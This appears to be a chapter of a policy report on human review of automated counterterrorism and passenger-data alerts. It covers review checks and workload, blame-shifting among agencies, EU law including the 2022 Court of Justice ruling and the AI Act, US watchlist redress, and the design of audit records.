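| 1 | The reviewer opens the original data with the score hidden, then records a provisional decision and the reason for it | Tested only outside counterterrorism, with mixed results |
| 2 | The screen shows the score and links each reason to the record or passage behind it. The reviewer checks these and makes a final decision | Tested only outside counterterrorism |
| 3 | The screen also gives the precision and sensitivity for this type of alert, and the number of cases behind each figure | Recommended by the Turing Institute's research with British intelligence staff. Experiments outside counterterrorism disagree about the effect |
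| 4 | About one alert in 50 is a planted test | Used and tested in airport screening, but not on this kind of alert |
| 5 | A second reviewer examines a random sample without knowing the first decision | Second opinions tested only outside counterterrorism |
| 6 | An experienced officer re-examines a random sample of dismissed alerts | Supported by statistics, not by an experiment |

Nobody has tested the six steps together. An agency could introduce them in a randomly chosen half of its teams and use planted alerts in every team to compare how many threats each half finds. It should also compare how many innocent people each half forwards, because reviewers could otherwise do well by forwarding every alert.

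Reviewers should complete steps 1 to 3 before every final decision, but the other steps can wait if an alert is urgent. They should not delay a warning about an attack expected that evening so that a colleague can examine the alert blind.

The extra checks take a lot of time. Suppose an office reviews 100,000 alerts a year at ten minutes each, which takes about 16,700 hours. Planting 2,000 test alerts would add about 330 hours, blind review of 1,000 alerts would add about 170 hours, and rechecking 3,000 dismissals at half an hour each would add 1,500 hours. Together, the checks would increase the workload by 12%. If the office was already working at 90% of capacity, it would rise to about 101%, and the backlog would grow.

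Rechecking only 300 dismissals would keep the load below 94%, but the office could then be confident only that it had missed no more than about 1,000 leads, rather than about 100. The larger sample would require more reviewers or fewer alerts, and the easiest way to reduce alerts is to retire rules that produce no leads.

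## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even careful checks let some mistakes through. A wrongly detained traveller needs someone with the power to correct the decision, and the agency needs to know which part of the process failed. Both are hard to identify because several organisations contribute to each decision.

### How each participant can blame another

Suppose border officers detain Alexej Judin, the German passenger from the earlier example, because they mistake him for the suspect Aleksei Yudin. An old investigation file gives Yudin's height as 190 cm, 25 cm more than Judin's, but nobody copied his height into the watchlist record.

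| Participant | What it decided | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| List owner | To accept a record without a height | The investigators who supplied the record |
| Software maker | How the program scores similar names | The border agency, which chose a low threshold |
| Border agency | The threshold, the number of reviewers and the time they get | The reviewer, who was free to reject the match |
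| Reviewer | To confirm the match | The list owner, whose record was incomplete |
| Officer | To detain Judin instead of questioning him briefly | The reviewer, who had confirmed the match |

Each excuse is partly true. The border agency's excuse is the weakest, because it could have tested the threshold and given reviewers time to ask for the missing height. The reviewer could have left the match unresolved, but may not have known there was a height to ask for.

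*Overdue Scrutiny for Watch Listing and Risk Prediction*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez, 2023), describes several layers of review in the American watchlisting process that add little. The National Counterterrorism Center, which handles nominations linked to international terrorism, largely defers to the nominating agency. The Threat Screening Center then accepts nearly every nomination and seems mainly to check that the paperwork is in order. No agency answers for the quality of a listing, and each has reasons to nominate more people.

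A high acceptance rate could also mean that nominations were careful. But a 2014 review found that after the failed airliner bombing of December 2009, the screening centre had added people in bulk because of their connections to five countries, without the individual suspicion the rules require.

A person on a watchlist may meet only the last person to act on the alert. Saadiq Long, a US Air Force veteran with no criminal record, sued the Oklahoma City police in January 2023 after officers had repeatedly stopped his car, handcuffed him twice and arrested him at gunpoint. One of the officers had received an automatic licence plate alert that linked the car to a terrorist watchlist. The department later told its officers not to stop drivers solely because of watchlist status, but it had no power over the federal listing.

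### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human often absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

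One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had been signalled to close. The operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly manually at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases, the operators or pilots made mistakes that designers and managers had made more likely.

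If an agency gives a reviewer 20 seconds per terrorism alert and hides the original data, the reviewer's name will still be on any decision that proves wrong. The agency can then retrain or dismiss the reviewer and keep the system as it is.

Elish's cases illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is. Not everyone who gets the blame is a scapegoat. The Manchester inquiry criticised an MI5 officer for a delay that the officer could have avoided by speaking to a colleague. It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the evidence, the time and the authority to decide differently. If any of these was missing, whoever withheld it should answer for at least part of the mistake.

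Sometimes the government pays and no individual publicly takes the blame. The United States apologised to Brandon Mayfield in 2006 and paid him $2 million for the false fingerprint match.

### Individual review of European passenger matches

The EU's 2016 directive on passenger name records requires staff at the national passenger information units to review every match before they pass it to the police or another authority. That authority may not make a decision that seriously affects a passenger based solely on the automated result. Passengers can ask to see and correct their data, claim compensation and go to court.

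The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) examined how countries had carried out the directive. All had written the review duty into national law. Some designed their computer systems to require a manual check, and others relied on internal procedures. The document does not compare how long reviewers spent on a match or what evidence they needed to confirm one.

In 2019 the software picked out 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and after review the units referred 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities. Reviewers therefore dismissed roughly four matches in five. German reviewers dismissed about 59% in 2025. Both dismissal rates cover terrorism and other serious crime together.

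The European Commission treats the small share of passengers whose data went to the authorities as evidence that the system is well targeted. But the share would also be small if reviewers dismissed matches at random. To tell good targeting from random dismissal, the units would need to know what happened to the matches they forwarded, and in some countries the police told them little. Police cited confidentiality, unfinished investigations and data protection. In one country they thought reporting back on individual cases would be unlawful.

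The directive also requires the units to log each time someone consults or discloses passenger data, and to keep the logs for five years. Every country had adopted the duty to keep logs, but three had not correctly adopted all the rules on what the logs must contain. Three had not adopted the five-year rule, and two others had set a different period. One had not required its unit to show the logs to the data protection authority, and two others had adopted this requirement incorrectly. Even a complete log records only who opened a file and for what purpose, not why the reviewer confirmed or dismissed the match.

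### What the EU's Court of Justice added in 2022

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger data law, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In its judgment of June 21, 2022, the court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. For human review, it set several conditions:

- Each unit must have clear, precise and objective criteria for its reviewers. These must help them judge whether the match really concerns somebody who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated.
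- The unit must document its processing of the data, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The police must take account of the reviewer's result and, where appropriate, prefer it to the software's.
- The pattern rules must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as facts that point towards guilt.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to tell why such a system had produced a match, so the reviewer would have nothing to check and the passenger could not challenge the result effectively. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers a model that a person approves and freezes after it has learned from old data. Such a model no longer changes by itself, but the court's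 reasoning still applies if reviewers can't tell why it produced a match.

At the first stage of a complaint, the authorities must tell the passenger enough to decide whether to go to court, but they do not have to reveal the secret rules. In court, the judge must be able to examine the rules and the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless the passenger's access would threaten national security.

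The judges noted that a substantial share of matches had proved wrong after review. This partly answers the complaint by Wernick and colleagues that the court had not considered how many false alerts reviewers would face. But the judgment sets no maximum workload for reviewers and no minimum time for a review, so a unit could adopt excellent criteria and still leave its staff too little time to apply them.

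### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has broader rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing and border control. The maker must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the Judin example, these duties would make it harder for the software maker and the border agency to put all the blame on the reviewer.

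The act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a search for an unknown face in a large database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a simple check that travellers are who they claim to be.

The second check is valuable only if it is independent. In the earlier example of 6,362 face searches, one reviewer who accepted a wrong candidate 1% of the time would make about 63 false identifications. A second reviewer with the same error rate, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce them to about one. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, all 63 would remain. The act requires the two people to check "separately" but does not expressly require the second to work without knowing the first result, a safeguard the inspector general had recommended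 after the Mayfield case.

The act has wide exceptions. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service may not have to follow it. Simple pattern rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the act, although the passenger data directive still applies to them.

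As of December 2026, the two-person rule is not yet binding. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponement covers AI used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

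Systems already in use before that date are generally exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that buys a face search system in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before the two-person rule applied, though it could adopt the rule earlier.

The European Union also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, which an agency can do without checking whether its reviewers have learned anything.

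### The three stages of American redress

In the United States, a traveller who suspects a watchlist problem can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, which the Transportation Security Administration runs. The Government Accountability Office describes three stages of redress, but most people can use only the first.

1. The traveller applies online. If the complaint concerns the watchlist, the program sends it to the Threat Screening Center, which consults the agencies behind the listing. The traveller then receives a letter, which may say that the government has made any necessary changes. It may also contain a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights, so that the system does not confuse the traveller with a suspect again.
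2. A US citizen, national or permanent resident who could not board a plane because of the No Fly List can ask for more information. The government may confirm the listing and, where possible, give reasons. The person can send evidence in reply.
3. The head of the TSA decides whether to keep the person on the No Fly List, move them to a less restrictive list, remove them, or send the case back to the screening centre.

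The reasons given at the second stage can be too vague to answer. Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez mention a man who learned only that he had travelled to a particular country in a particular year. They also say that no formal appeal exists, but GAO calls the third stage an administrative appeal. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call this stage an appeal, because the official who decides belongs to the same department and no independent judge takes part.

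Few people get that far. Between December 2021 and September 2023, Americans and permanent residents sent the program about 20,000 complaints. Only 289 of these, or 1.5%, concerned the watchlist. Nine people used the second stage. By the end of the period, the government had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and eight cases were still open. One person reached the third stage and stayed on the No Fly List.

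Most travellers who suspect they are on the watchlist are wrong. In 2022, only nine of 370 complainants who believed they were listed were. Extra screening has many other causes, including random selection, a criminal record and an immigration problem.

Just Security reports the oversight board's finding that the government removed about a third of the 268 Americans on the list who sought redress in 2022 and 2023. GAO probably examined the same group, since its 289 cases minus the 21 mistaken identities also leave 268. In total, 88 people were removed, nine moved to a less restrictive part of the list, and 171 saw no change.

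A third is a high share, given that the screening centre has to review listed Americans' records twice a year and the nominating agencies have to review them annually. In some cases new information may have arrived with the complaint, but in others the routine review probably missed an outdated listing. That share can't be extended to all of the roughly 6,000 listed Americans, because people with a strong case may be more likely to complain.

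The process also misses some causes of error because the redress office receives no record of how the screener made the match. The office can find out that a traveller is not the suspect, but not whether the screener ignored a photograph, misread a birth date or followed a badly chosen threshold. It can prevent the same mistake from happening to that traveller again, but the next person with a similar name faces the same problem.

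The government also sets no overall deadline for answering complaints. GAO recommended setting one and monitoring delays better. These were among its 24 recommendations on listing and redress, 23 of which were still open in August 2025. A lawsuit can prompt a faster review. When the screening centre learns that someone with a watchlist-related complaint has also sued, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that could affect the listing.

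Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they have limited what the government can do. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Yonas Fikre, an American, could continue his case even though the government had removed him from the No Fly List and stated that it would not put him back based on current information. The Court reasoned that the government had not shown that it would never list him again for similar conduct.

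A person removed from one list can remain on another. Ashraf Maniar, an American from California, got his name off the No Fly List but apparently stayed on the wider watchlist, according to Levinson-Waldman and Gutiérrez. Pakistan's intelligence service detained and interrogated him for four days when he visited relatives in 2020. The redress program handles only travel problems, so it offers little to someone whose trouble is with a bank or the local police.

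### Whether to tell people that they are listed

The government normally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is on the watchlist. It argues that suspects who learned they were listed could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence, and could work out which source or method had led investigators to them.

Critics reply that people can't correct a mistake they are not allowed to know about. Just Security quotes members of Congress who object that travellers must refute the allegations "without knowing what they are". A suspect whom officers search on every flight may also guess why, and secrecy then protects little.

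The figure of nine in 370 weakens that last argument because it suggests that people are bad at guessing whether they are listed. It also shows how many worried travellers the government could reassure. But if the government told all unlisted travellers that they were not on the list, anyone it refused to answer would know they were on it. It therefore has to give harmless complainants and suspects the same answer, unless it is willing to disclose some listings.

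The oversight board proposed a limited change in January 2025. The government would tell Americans they were on the Selectee List, whose members get extra screening, if officers had repeatedly sent them for further inspection and they had complained. This is reasonable, because these people already know they are being inspected repeatedly. The government might need an exception for people under active investigation.

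The board also suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearance see the classified evidence on a client's behalf. Such a lawyer could notice that an accusation came from a single informant or that two records described different people. But a lawyer who can't discuss the evidence with the client may never learn that the client was in hospital on the day of an alleged meeting.

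Neither proposal would help foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the list. About 6,000 of the 1.1 million people on it are Americans. Travis LeBlanc, then a member of the board, suggested extending redress to citizens of closely allied countries.

### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could examine classified records that travellers and journalists cannot see. It published its watchlist report on January 23, 2025. A few days later, President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members after pressing them to resign.

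By April 2026 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had one member left, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board should have five members and needs three to conduct official oversight business. Its staff still publish reports under a policy for periods without a quorum.

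One of these reports, on surveillance of foreigners' communications, largely praised the program and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' data too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's initials. The board told Nextgov that its staff reports were professional and that it had adopted the policy in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

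The staff may be right about the program, and their facts are valuable because they have access to secret records. But a report on a disputed subject is more credible when members of both parties have questioned the evidence and can publish a dissent. The removals also give future members a reason to avoid criticising the president's agencies.

Even the full board had limited power. Just Security reports that the watchlist agencies prevented it from publishing some information of a kind it could previously disclose. Other overseers remain, including GAO, the courts and the departments' inspectors general. Inspectors general can investigate a complaint and recommend changes, but they can't necessarily give the person who complained a remedy.

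### Whether human review excuses bad software

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green compared 41 such policies with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The rules then legitimise faulty or controversial software, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the software works.

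The European passenger system partly fits this argument. The directive survived in court partly because a person reviews each match, even though most of the software's matches were wrong. Without that review, the judges might have required more accurate software or struck the system down.

But the same reviewers dismissed about 4,800 of every 5,900 matches in 2019. If the software had sent all its matches straight to the police, over five times as many passengers would have faced further action. These figures show that the reviewers didn't simply approve every match. They don't measure how good the reviewers were, because some of the dismissals may have been mistakes and some of the forwarded matches were surely false.

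Green's argument is most convincing for predictions. A reviewer can often disprove a name match with a photograph that the software did not use, but has no similar way to test a score for how dangerous somebody might become, and may have little to add except a guess. Human review is therefore a good reason to tolerate an imprecise name search, but it does little to justify an unproven risk score.

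Whether human review helps also depends on what the agency would do without it. Reviewers reduce the harm if the agency would use the software anyway. But if the agency could get permission to use it only by promising human review, the review is partly responsible for every false match that remains. Giving up the software would also mean losing any real leads it produces, so counting false matches isn't enough to decide whether review helps.

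Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that reviewers can provide the promised oversight. The public would then have a chance to examine and approve the plan. Security agencies could not publish every rule or test case, but they could publish how many planted alerts their reviewers caught and how many innocent people the reviewers forwarded, or show the details to an overseer with security clearance.

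### A decision record that an auditor can follow

Oversight depends on what the reviewer wrote down at the time. The record has to let an auditor see the case as the reviewer saw it, because watchlists, software and memories all change. For the mistaken match with Judin, it might contain the following:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The alert as it appeared on the screen | Name similarity 67%, threshold 65%, no photograph or height |
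| The versions in use | The matching software and the watchlist record as they stood at 09:10 |
| Evidence opened, and evidence that was missing | Booking and passport opened. Height not requested |
| First decision, before seeing the score | Inconclusive |
| Final decision and reasons | Match, because the birthplace fits and the dates agree if day and month are swapped |
| Evidence against the decision | Different passport and nationality |
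| Who decided and who checked | Reviewer 12, then reviewer 31, who knew the first result |
| Times | Opened at 09:40, decided at 09:43 |
| What the officer received | "Confirmed match", with no mention of the missing height |
| Action and later correction | Detained at 10:15. Released at 14:20, after investigators supplied the height |

An auditor could now divide the responsibility. The reviewer changed an inconclusive result to a match after seeing the score, and did not ask for a height. The second check was not blind. The officer could not have known how weak the match was. If other records also show three-minute decisions, the auditor should ask the agency about its staffing before blaming reviewer 12.

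For face searches, the AI Act will require logs to record the time of each use, the database searched, the image that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The logs do not have to include their reasons. An auditor could therefore confirm that two people took part, but could not tell whether the second checked the match independently or simply agreed with the first.

The software can fill in most of the record automatically, which also makes it harder for anyone to change the record later to make a decision look better. Any later change should appear as a new entry beside the old one. The reviewer has to write only the reasons for the decision and the evidence against it. If this takes 20 seconds per alert, an office with 100,000 alerts a year will need about 560 extra hours, which adds 3% to the 16,700 hours it spends on reviews. Two minutes per alert would add 20%,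 so obvious dismissals should need only a few words.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months and the passenger directive's period is five years, but the FBI agent who mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List did not learn of the error until more than eight years later. Keeping records that long also creates a risk, because a file on a dismissed alert may make an innocent person look suspicious the next time. An agency could store old records separately, let only auditors and redress staff open them, and log every search.
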